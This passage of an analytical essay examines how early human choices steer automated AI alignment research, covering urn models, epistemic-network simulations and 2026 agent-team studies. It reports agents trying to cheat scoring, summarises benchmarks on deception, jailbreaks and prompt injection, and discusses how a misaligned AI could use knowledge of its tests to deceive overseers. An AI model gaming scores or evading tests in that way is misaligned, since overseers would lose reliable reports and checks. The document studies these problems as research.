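Suppose instead that research comes in rounds, and that the copiers in each round copy only from the previous round. The expected imbalance then falls by the fraction e every round, no matter how much research the field has already done.

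| Share of projects that explore (e) | If all past work counts equally, total research must grow by | If only the last round counts, rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10 to the power 30 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 7 |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1 |

*Research needed to halve the expected imbalance between two equally good directions.*

Feedback also acts faster. With s at 0.1, the odds of the better direction rise by 10% a round, and its share of the work grows from a tenth to half in about 23 rounds. Agents that completed a round every week would reach that point in under six months.

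When memory is short, a direction can disappear by chance if a round contains only a few projects and nobody explores, and no later round will copy it. Still, how long old work continues to influence new projects may matter more than how much new work the agents produce. Automated researchers probably fall between long and short memory, since their training data contain decades of papers but a leaderboard or a forum shows them mainly what their peers did recently.

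### The limits of parallel labour

Running many agents at once does not avoid the problem if they all look in the same places. In their weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues had a model sort the agents' ideas into eleven method families, including self-training, data filtering and a catch-all "other" category. Suppose that exactly one family contains the right approach, that each family is equally likely to be that one, and that every agent works in the same two families. The chance that any agent succeeds is then at most 2/11, or about 18%, no matter how many agents are running.

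Spreading agents across families becomes more valuable as labour becomes more abundant. Suppose each agent working in the right family has a 1% chance of success. With 110 agents, putting them all in two families gives an overall chance of about 8%, while dividing them equally among all eleven gives about 10%. With 1,100 agents, the figures are 18% and 63%, so concentrating a team that large wastes most of its effort.

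The ceiling is this low only if all the families are equally promising. If the two that agents prefer have a 60% chance of containing the answer, the ceiling is 60%, and the concentration may be sensible. The ceiling also doesn't apply to agents that move to another family after repeated failures. How much the concentration limits research therefore depends on whether agents have good reasons for their preference and whether failure changes it.

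Judgements have a similar limit. Suppose N agents each estimate how promising a direction is, and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is r. Averaging cancels the part of each error that is particular to one agent but leaves the part they share. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the errors of 1,000 agents have a correlation r of 0.1, the effective number of agents is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten. Another 9,000 agents would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would raise the effective number for the original 1,000 agents to about 91. A company that wants reliable judgements would therefore gain more from models with different training data than from extra copies of one model. The correlation of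 0.1 is only an illustration. Because r measures correlation between errors, not opinions, agents that agree because the evidence is clear are no less reliable.

### Dividing the work

Philosophers of science have asked how a community can avoid putting everyone on the same approach. In the 1990s Philip Kitcher considered scientists choosing between rival methods, where each extra worker on a method adds less than the last. Suppose only one of two methods can solve a problem. With 100 people on the first, the chance of success is 60%. With 80 on the first and 20 on the second, the chances are 58% for the first and 15% for the second, which add up to 73%. The community does better if some people work on the less promising method, though each of them might think the other method is more likely to succeed.

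They may do so to get more credit. If everyone working on the successful method shares the credit equally, a person in the crowd of 100 can expect 0.6% of it. After the split, people can expect about 0.73% with the first method and 0.75% with the second, so hardly anyone has a reason to move. Michael Strevens later analysed the rule that gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* reports that Kitcher and Strevens both concluded that the way science already assigns credit serves science's aims best.

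It is unclear whether this would carry over to automated researchers. Copies of one model do not compete for jobs or prizes, and if they all try to raise the same score, none has an incentive to choose a less crowded method. The people running them could create one, for example by rewarding results from neglected families of methods, or they could assign agents to different methods.

### Who sees whose results

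Another way to preserve variety is to restrict what researchers learn from each other. Zollman, a philosopher, argued for this in 2007 with an example of four medical researchers comparing an old, well-understood treatment with a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they favour. The two who try the new treatment both get mildly disappointing results by bad luck, which happens 16% of the time in the example. When all four share their findings, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They now all favour the old treatment, and since working on it reveals nothing about the new one, nobody will discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own results, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

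Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement, researchers sat in a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in another, everyone saw all the results. Researchers in the circle reached the truth more often but took much longer. A run of unlucky results discouraged a few of them instead of the whole group, and the rest could hold on to a correct minority view until better data arrived.

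*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats the simulations with a much wider range of settings and shows that the circle's advantage is fragile. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups with full communication reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. Groups arranged in a circle reached it in every run, but took 1,977 rounds.

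Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the group is small, each round brings little data and the options are nearly equal. Even then, they thought it was better to have some researchers who are stubborn or who explore, or to require more evidence before the group gives up on an option. Either can keep an unpopular option alive without anyone ignoring good data. Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. When agents did this often enough, full communication was better than the circle, although that effect also shrank when the options were easier to tell apart.

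Choosing a research direction by its score is probably one of the easy cases, since agents can run many experiments and share all the results. Choosing a framing looks harder because there may be few informative experiments, and work within the established framing may provide as little evidence about its rivals as work on the old treatment did about the new one. If the errors of thousands of agents are correlated, the agents may behave more like a small group and lose the safety of a large one.

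How agents copy matters as well as how much they see. In *Better than Best*, Wu simulated groups working on a complex problem. Groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Always copying the best can bring everyone to the same solution too early. If that holds for automated research, a shared leaderboard may be more useful when agents do not all start from the top entry.

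### What the models cannot show

No one has measured e or s for alignment research, so the calculations above show how sensitive the outcome is to these quantities but do not predict what will happen in the field. Rosenstock and colleagues likewise say that models of scientific communities point to things that might happen in real groups and deserve investigation, and that the match between a model and any actual community is loose at best. They most trust findings that hold under many different assumptions, such as the finding that a community needs a period of diverse opinion before it settles.

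The urn models also fix the options in advance. No agent in them can invent a third direction, combine two, or realise that both rest on a mistake. Agents that were good at any of these could leave a bad path much faster than the formulas predict, though agents that only recombined existing ideas might not leave it at all.

A model's fit to historical records cannot establish that a research direction survived because of its early lead. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which success reflects talent, there is a path-dependent model that predicts exactly the same histories, and vice versa. If the same reasoning applies to research directions, the growth curve of a direction that went from 10% to 90% of all papers cannot show whether it was better all along or benefited from a few lucky early results. Separating the two explanations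 requires information from outside the record, such as results from rerunning the process from different starting points.

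## Experiments that gave automated researchers their directions

In two small studies published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave some teams of AI agents a research direction, let other teams choose their own, and compared the scores. Assigned directions helped a great deal in the April study but made no measurable difference in the August one. Neither comparison tested agendas or framings.

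### Nine agents on one problem

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and its weak teacher had half a billion. On the main dataset, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each method's score was its PGR, the share of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's ceiling that the method recovered.

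Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Their score is probably somewhat inflated, because they could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to suit those test examples. Agents in both studies also sometimes tried to cheat the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

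Each of the nine agents had started from a different direction. Clark (2026) quotes the researchers' description of these directions as "very ambiguous and short" in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter about AI research. One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that draw out the strong model's knowledge without any labels. Two others, which Anthropic mentions, were to use interpretability tools and to reweight the training data. A second team of nine agents had the same tools but no directions. It improved more slowly and finished at a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. Agents without directions therefore did far better than the two researchers had, and giving each agent a sentence or so of direction came with a further gain of about 0.3.

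Clark says people's only meaningful role in this research was setting the directions. But people also picked the problem, the two models, the datasets and the score, and supplied working code for the methods they had tuned. Both teams received all of this, so comparing them cannot show how much it mattered.

The directions may have helped because they were varied, whether or not anyone could judge well which would work. Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so the researchers would have missed some that worked if they had assigned only the directions they believed in. The five methods that the study describes in detail work in different ways, yet all scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One favours training examples whose weak label matches the labels of examples that the strong model represents similarly inside its network. It reached 0.75, and the researchers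 describe it as alien.

### How quickly the ideas converged

To measure variety, Wen and colleagues calculated each team's idea entropy across their eleven method families. If pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, then:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits if every agent works in the same family and 1 bit if the agents split equally between two. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.17 bits, the maximum for a team of nine.

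The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the team with directions stayed spread out. This is consistent with variety causing the higher score, but there was only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team read each other's findings, so they were not nine independent trials. Perhaps one undirected agent had an early success with self-training and the rest followed it, and another undirected team would have settled on a better method.

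Copying probably doesn't explain all of the skew. In a preliminary test, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of research ideas before any agent had run an experiment. This pool was also heavily skewed toward directions such as self-training, even though there were no results to copy. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate made the pool more varied but did not remove the skew. The model seems to already prefer certain ideas, which is consistent with an inherited prior, but the test does not show where the preference came from.

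### How much to prescribe

The pool of ideas was part of an attempt to give agents more specific guidance. Agents given ready-made ideas from it made much less progress than agents given vague directions, which worked out the details themselves. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the skew in the pool, which passed to the agents, and to the many ideas that sounded well founded but did not work. An agent with a vague direction could change course after a bad early result, while an agent committed to a specific idea kept using computing power on it.

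Fixed workflows had a similar effect. Agents that had to propose an idea, make a plan, write the code, test it and run the full training, in that order, did worse than agents with no prescribed steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents without the workflow would first run a small experiment to check it, while the workflow led agents to go straight to full training.

Wen and colleagues also compared their agents with evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and modifies ideas according to their PGR alone. The program can keep the search varied by favouring neglected directions, but it may abandon a direction because of a fault in one attempt, such as a badly chosen setting that made training unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, fix it and try again. A low score can result from a bad direction or a clumsy first attempt, so scores alone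 may not correct early choices.

These comparisons come from development logs, and the researchers did not repeat them at full scale. The specific ideas also came from Claude, so the results do not show how agents respond to specific ideas from people. They still suggest that people may guide agents better with a short statement of direction than with a detailed plan. If that holds for larger agendas, a well-described open question could be more useful to leave behind than a list of experiments.

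### Other datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline, according to Anthropic. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

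They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using the company's own training systems. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's opinion, trains on the result, and then repeats the estimate with the trained model's help. It had reached 0.78 on the small models. On Sonnet 4 it improved the score by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's opinions too crudely, by asking only for a one-word choice between A and B. The trial tested one method applied in one way, so it is weak evidence about whether such methods can transfer in general.

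The failure does show how much the agents' success depended on the test bed that people had built. The agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given, and some approaches, including reinforcement learning, mostly failed on models this small. When people choose a test bed that needs little compute, they also influence which directions will look promising.

### Thirty human ideas

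The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers many more problems. It addresses ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The title of an earlier version did not include the word "well-characterized". The restriction is important because every failure in the study already had published benchmarks.

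Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model on one processor. A method's score on a benchmark was how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the scores. A method that closed 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 32% overall, rather than the ordinary average of 43%. A method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero overall, even if it improved the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

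Of 1,601 proposed methods, the best for each failure closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task). The top method for each failure also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents never saw. In a separate trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. These agents worked on the large model directly, so they did not have to carry over a method discovered on a small one.

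Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per failure and could count the best of those noisy scores, while people submitted their ideas without seeing any results.

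The more informative test of early influence compared 30 new teams that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 that chose their own direction. Agents in the guided teams had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could leave it if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. Their instructions described the idea as an anchor that the search should keep returning to, but also as "not a cage". On average, the guided teams scored about the same as the others. The 30 pairs were spread unevenly across alignment failures, with seven on jailbreaks and only one on power seeking, so the finding is better supported for some failures than for others.

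All five agents in a guided team had started from the same idea, so Chen and colleagues ran a further test on jailbreaks to see whether five different ideas would work better. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one that all their agents shared, and seven received five, one for each agent. Neither kind of guidance helped. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

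The different starting ideas made the search more varied at first. Entropy across eight method families was 1.9 bits for teams with five ideas, equivalent to an even spread over 3.7 families, and 1.5 bits for teams that shared one idea, equivalent to 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the eleven most recent methods belong to one family.

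This is the clearest measurement so far of an early human choice fading. The variety that people supplied lasted for a small fraction of the search, and the agents lost it without outside correction. But entropy measures how concentrated a team is, not which family it has concentrated on. Teams that began with different ideas might all have ended up with the same method, or each might have settled near its own starting point. Only in the first case would the influence of the starting ideas have vanished. The equal scores show that the human ideas neither helped nor hurt much, but they don't show which case occurred, since different methods can work equally well.

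### Convergence on published methods

For each failure, most agents used the same kind of training. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. For seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the methods. But these types are broad, and methods within one type could differ in their data and added techniques. When Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into finer families, the entropy of their distribution across families averaged about half its maximum.

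The researchers attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, which is plausible because every agent read the same survey of published methods. But the rules also narrowed the choice. Agents could not take training data from a more capable model, so the target model's own answers were an obvious source. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, which the researchers attribute to the limit of 30 minutes on one processor.

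The agents may also have converged on self-distillation for sycophancy because it works. Self-distillation trains a model to match the output it gives under better conditions, for example without pressure from a user. In another test, the researchers restricted agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The best methods closed only 6.0% of the gap with public data and 4.5% when the agents could construct their own. Also allowing self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each condition was a single run, but the differences are large. The literature seems to have led the agents to a method much better than supervised fine-tuning, though these results don't show whether it also kept them from finding something better still.

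Agents did change methods when another method scored better. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, where a model answers confidently when it does not know, they began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and moved to preference optimization about halfway through. Feedback therefore overcame their initial preference within two days, in a task with frequent and fairly reliable scores. Both methods were well established in the literature, so this is stronger evidence that agents can switch between known directions than that they would leave a research agenda.

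The relationship between variety and progress is less clear. On average over the ten runs, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the exploratory phase was the productive one. But variety declined only slightly over the run. The best score so far also tends to rise fastest at the start of any search, when the easy improvements remain, so the pattern would probably appear even if variety had no effect.

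### Pushing agents away from the literature

Two smaller tests tried to change how closely the agents followed published work.

In one experiment, agents could train a model only with methods rated above 60 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 100. A version of Claude with web search rated how surprising each proposed method would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Without this rule, a typical agent's idea had scored 33, compared with 42 for the human ideas, when three Claude models judged them. The scale defines 33 as an obvious combination of standard techniques and 42 as just inside the range for non-obvious adaptations. By these ratings, the agents' ordinary proposals stayed somewhat closer to published work than the researchers' did, but the models that judged them may share the agents' blind spots.

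Chen and colleagues tried the rule on two failures, and its effects differed. For sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34% of the gap with the rule. They also ran an open-ended audit, in which another model invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. There, the novel method did worse than the conventional one and barely better than no training. For power seeking, the best score was 41% with or without the rule, but the novel method was much safer in the audit.

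The power-seeking result casts more doubt on the idea that agents will correct their own course. The agents' usual approach had apparently made them miss a better method. Since the two methods tied on the benchmarks, an agent looking at the leaderboard would have had no reason to prefer the safer one. Only one run per failure used the rule, so both results could be flukes.

The other test removed the literature survey. Agents working on sycophancy without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap when they had a survey prepared in advance, and 20.7% when they had none. If the difference is real, published work was helping them. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than these two figures do. Agents with both full internet access and a survey reached only 23.3%. The researchers compared only scores, and did not report whether agents without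 the survey proposed a wider range of methods. In any case, these agents would still have known much of the literature from their training.

The researchers also tried removing the shared forum, and the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in single runs. Wen and colleagues had found during development that agents did best when each had a local copy of everybody's findings to browse, because a keyword search returned only what an agent already knew to look for. Both results favour wide sharing and agree with the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, in which restricting communication helped only on hard problems. Neither study tested whether sharing also made the agents converge sooner.

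### Why assigned directions helped only once

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the teams received different kinds of guidance. In the comparison of 30 guided and 30 unguided teams, every agent in a guided team started from the same researcher's idea, so the comparison tests whether that idea is a better starting point than one the agents would choose themselves. In the weak-to-strong study, each agent received a different direction to keep the agents from all pursuing the same approach.

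The test with five ideas per team is closer to the weak-to-strong study, but its agents did not keep to different ideas for long. It therefore shows that five different starting ideas did not help, but not whether lasting variety would have. The form of the guidance may explain the difference. An agent could test a complete method in a few attempts, and if it scored poorly, the instructions allowed the agent to move on. A direction such as using interpretability tools covers many methods, so one bad score is little evidence against it. The leaderboard may also have drawn agents away from their starting ideas, since Chen and colleagues had them read it before every new method.

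The agents' prior reading probably matters too. Guided and unguided teams in the August study read the same survey, and the human researchers drew on the same literature. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both write-ups cite two of the same earlier papers. Giving such an idea to agents that have already read its sources adds little. Wen and colleagues describe no comparable survey, so their undirected agents may have started out knowing of fewer options.

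Chance could also account for part of the April result. Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without, and nobody knows how much the final PGR would vary between identical teams. The August comparisons are much better replicated. The August agents also ran on a newer model and worked on failures with well-developed literatures, whereas the April agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which is still an open problem and on which the standard methods scored poorly. Prompting agents to explore would plausibly help more where the obvious methods work badly.

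These explanations would not be especially hard to separate. Researchers could give teams a short direction, a complete method or nothing, each with and without a survey, and run ten teams in each of the six conditions. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so a team of five agents would cost $960 for 48 hours. Sixty teams would cost about $58,000, plus the computing power for training. Recording each team's final methods as well as its score would show whether the starting point had a lasting effect.

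### The choices both studies left alone

In both studies, people stated the problems and chose the benchmarks, and teams with and without directions received the same problems and benchmarks. The comparisons therefore do not show how a different framing would have changed the research. Both studies also used tasks that were scored automatically, unlike the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

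One of the side experiments by Chen and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. They had a team work on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model, and scored the team's work on one benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. They then had three teams of eight agents work on resisting jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method had almost no effect, on average, on the benchmarks it had not seen. Adding agents and trying more methods, 453 in all, did nothing to fix this.

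The rules about what counted as a success were just as important. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on one jailbreak benchmark and 95.2% on another, while the accepted ones closed 28.6% and 43.1%. Some of the rejected models answered only about 6% of harmless requests. If people had defined the problem only as refusing harmful requests, the same agents would have put these models at the top of the leaderboard.

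Agents may keep improving on even a broad set of benchmarks after the scores have stopped being informative. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard for two failures, deception and prompt injection, scoring each from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Nearly all the improvement in the audit had therefore come by the middle of the ranking. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may no longer identify safer methods, or the small models may already be about as safe as they can get. The researchers audited four methods for each failure, too few to tell which explanation was right. The agents saw only the benchmark scores, so they had no reason to look for another measure.

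## Experiments on what models take from existing literature

Neither of Anthropic's studies could remove the influence of the human writing the agents had already learned from. Other researchers have measured parts of that influence by observing which papers models choose, or by changing the text models train on.

Models learn from existing research during training, and agents may also read it while working on a task. Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict text, so when asked for ideas, the model is more likely to name a method that appears in thousands of papers, surveys and tutorials than one from a single paper. The way a model generates text can exaggerate this difference. If it gives one method a probability of 60% and another 40%, and always picks the more likely one, it will propose the same method every time.

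An agent that reads papers while it works searches for them, picks some of the results and builds on a few of those. Search tools may rank well-known papers higher, and those papers mostly cite other well-known papers. But the agent can read a new finding, such as a refutation, on the day it appears, while a model's training reflects that finding only after developers train the model again.

### Which papers models pick

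An early audit by Andres Algaba and colleagues, described in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that language models generate reference lists of papers that fit the topic but tend to be prominent, recent and prestigious. Such an audit can't easily separate the effect of a paper's fame from that of its content.

Alemohammad and colleagues tried to isolate how a paper's content affects whether models cite it. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a family of techniques for training one model to imitate another. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and could cite at most ten. Without this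 limit, models in pilot runs cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no measurable preference among them.

If a model had picked at random, the most-cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6% of its citations. The actual share ranged from 23.3% to 30.2%, depending on the model. Each paper came up about 30 times, so random picking would have left essentially none uncited. But every model left at least two papers uncited, and one left 20.

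The models also tended to cite largely the same papers. The researchers calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper it saw. The correlation between two models' results averaged about 0.7, and it was almost as high for models from different companies as for models from the same company. The models tended to cite papers on core methods and theory more often than applied work, such as a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions.

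Agreement this close limits the benefit of combining models. By the earlier formula for averaging judgements, eleven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Preferences are not necessarily errors, but Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar limit when they measured how much bibliographies overlap. Two bibliographies by the same model shared, on average, half a paper more than expected by chance. Using all eleven models equally removed only 28% of this excess. The best mixture removed 45%, mostly by dropping the eight models with the strongest preferences, and the best single model removed 40%. A company that wants independent judgements may therefore need models that differ from each other more than rival companies' current models do.

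To test whether the favoured papers were simply better, the researchers gave the same blinded lists to eight experts, who completed 53 of the 120 tasks. The experts' choices were close to random. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance in this smaller set. The equivalent share was at least 24.5% for every model. The difference remained when the models, like the experts, only picked papers and didn't write a review.

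One person completed 41 of the 53 tasks, which weakens this comparison. Choices that look random could come from careful readers who judge each list differently, or from readers who did not much care which ten they picked. The experts' results still make it harder to argue that any competent reader would have ranked the papers as the models did, but they do not show which papers deserved the citations.

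It is still unclear where the ranking comes from. When other models rewrote every title and abstract, GPT-5 mini kept almost the same preferences, so it was not relying on memorised wording. It may have learned the field's opinion of each idea during training, in which case past human choices are steering it. Or the models may share a general standard for what looks citable, in which case a different citation history would have changed little. About 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's choices came from the invented details, mostly the authors' surnames, which have nothing to do with merit.

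### When most of the papers are AI-written

Alemohammad and colleagues also simulated a literature that fills up with AI writing. They used eight models from OpenAI and Google and excluded Anthropic's because they kept exceeding the citation limit. The 120 AI-written pieces from each round joined the pool of papers for the next, and by the twelfth round only one paper in twelve was real.

Over those rounds, the real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%. But when a real paper appeared on a list, the models cited it 63% of the time on average, up from 33% at the start. This rise may not mean that the models' preference for real papers grew. The models choose ten papers to cite from a list of 30, so they can cite only a third of the real papers when the whole list is real, but all of them when there are just two or three. Within the same round, the researchers found that models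 tended to cite a real paper more often when its list included fewer other real papers.

A large volume of generated pieces can therefore reduce the attention that human research receives, even from models that favour it. The influence of human research may fall more slowly than the attention it gets, because the generated pieces drew on earlier papers. In the last round, the models cited the earliest generated pieces, which drew only on real papers, about 40% of the times those pieces appeared. The rate for most later pieces was about 28%. The earliest pieces may have picked up some of the content that models favour from the real papers, and later pieces may have gradually lost it, but the study did not trace ideas between papers.

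The models' preferences correlated much less for generated pieces (0.20) than for real papers (0.68), although each model still had consistent favourites among the generated pieces. This is slight evidence that the models learned their shared ranking from the human literature, since a general sense of what a good paper looks like should apply to both. But the generated pieces were reviews and position papers rather than new research, and models may judge those differently.

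The simulation also left out the feedback that drives the urn models, because citing a paper did not make it more likely to appear again. A search tool that favours highly cited papers would add that feedback. Citing a paper is also different from adopting its approach. A closer test for automated research would be to show agents blinded summaries of possible projects and ask which they would pursue.

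### Changing the training text

Researchers can study the training route directly by training otherwise similar models on different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with writing about AI, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the text. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

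The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios but not another, to test whether any effect carried over to the second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
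|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

*Results from Tice and colleagues, before any training in helpfulness and safety.*

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further to be helpful and safe, a stage called post-training. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training and added a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples also chose it less often than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

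This experiment measured the models' conduct, not their choice of research. A model that picks the honest action in a scenario might propose the same research directions as one that does not. The results show that training on text about AI can give a model a tendency that later training does not fully remove. This makes it more plausible that models also learn to favor certain research ideas, but does not demonstrate it. Each condition was a single run on a model far smaller than commercial ones, and the post-training was simpler than what leading companies use.

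A further result suggests that such tendencies can still change after the original training. Tice and colleagues trained the finished baseline model on another billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. The original training had used about 550 billion. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had trained on such documents throughout. If leanings toward research ideas work the same way, developers could change them late and with relatively little training.

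Researchers could use the same technique to test whether those leanings exist. They could train one copy of a model on papers about interpretability and another on papers about weak-to-strong supervision, then ask both how they would approach an unfamiliar alignment problem. If their proposals still differed after post-training, the literature would have steered them through training alone.

### Keeping alignment research out of training data

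Some people want to keep alignment research out of models' training data for safety reasons. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a blog post from May 2023, argues that a misaligned AI would need to know a lot about how it is trained and tested to deceive people reliably. The post estimates that deleting the main alignment forums and the machine learning papers on the largest preprint site would remove about 80% of the dangerous material. One commenter thought deleting entire sites was too crude and suggested filtering out narrow topics instead, such as how people will test AI for deception.

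A model that knows nothing about alignment research would make a poor alignment researcher. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* proposes giving future systems more of this knowledge by collecting data on how alignment researchers work. The 2023 post acknowledges the objection but suggests that developers could address it by training in stages. They would first train a model without the alignment literature and check that it was safe, then train it on alignment research under close supervision. Even then, they might withhold the most sensitive material, such as the exact tests.

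Training in stages would protect the tests, but earlier human choices would still influence the model, because it would learn whatever leanings the literature contains in the last stage. Those leanings would be easier to control, though, because developers would have to decide which alignment research to include and could give less weight to an agenda that was merely popular.

Other researchers think that changing the training data would have very little effect. They argue that an AI capable of taking over the world could work out any ideas missing from its training data, and that a small amount of text would not change the aims of an AI with a strong drive to take over. One reply is that alignment writing may matter at an intermediate stage, when an AI can help design its successor but cannot yet foresee all the ways that could go wrong. An automated alignment researcher might well be at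 that stage.

The pretraining experiment does little to settle this dispute. It shows that 1% of the training text can greatly change a small model's behavior, but that 1% was more than five billion tokens, and alignment research makes up a tiny fraction of a normal training set. The filtered model's training data excluded discussion of AI in general, including fiction about evil machines, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers removed only the alignment research.

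The objection is also mainly about an AI's motives and its ability to evade people. Its choice of research method might depend on much less text than these do. Filtering the training data would not remove the papers that agents read while working, such as the survey that Anthropic's agents started from. To cut off the literature's influence, developers would also have to restrict what agents read.

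Researchers could give the weak-to-strong problem to a model that knew ordinary machine learning but no alignment research, and ask it to propose methods from scratch. If it soon came up with the standard methods, the dominance of those methods would owe little to the papers that introduced them.

### Finding methods that are not in the literature

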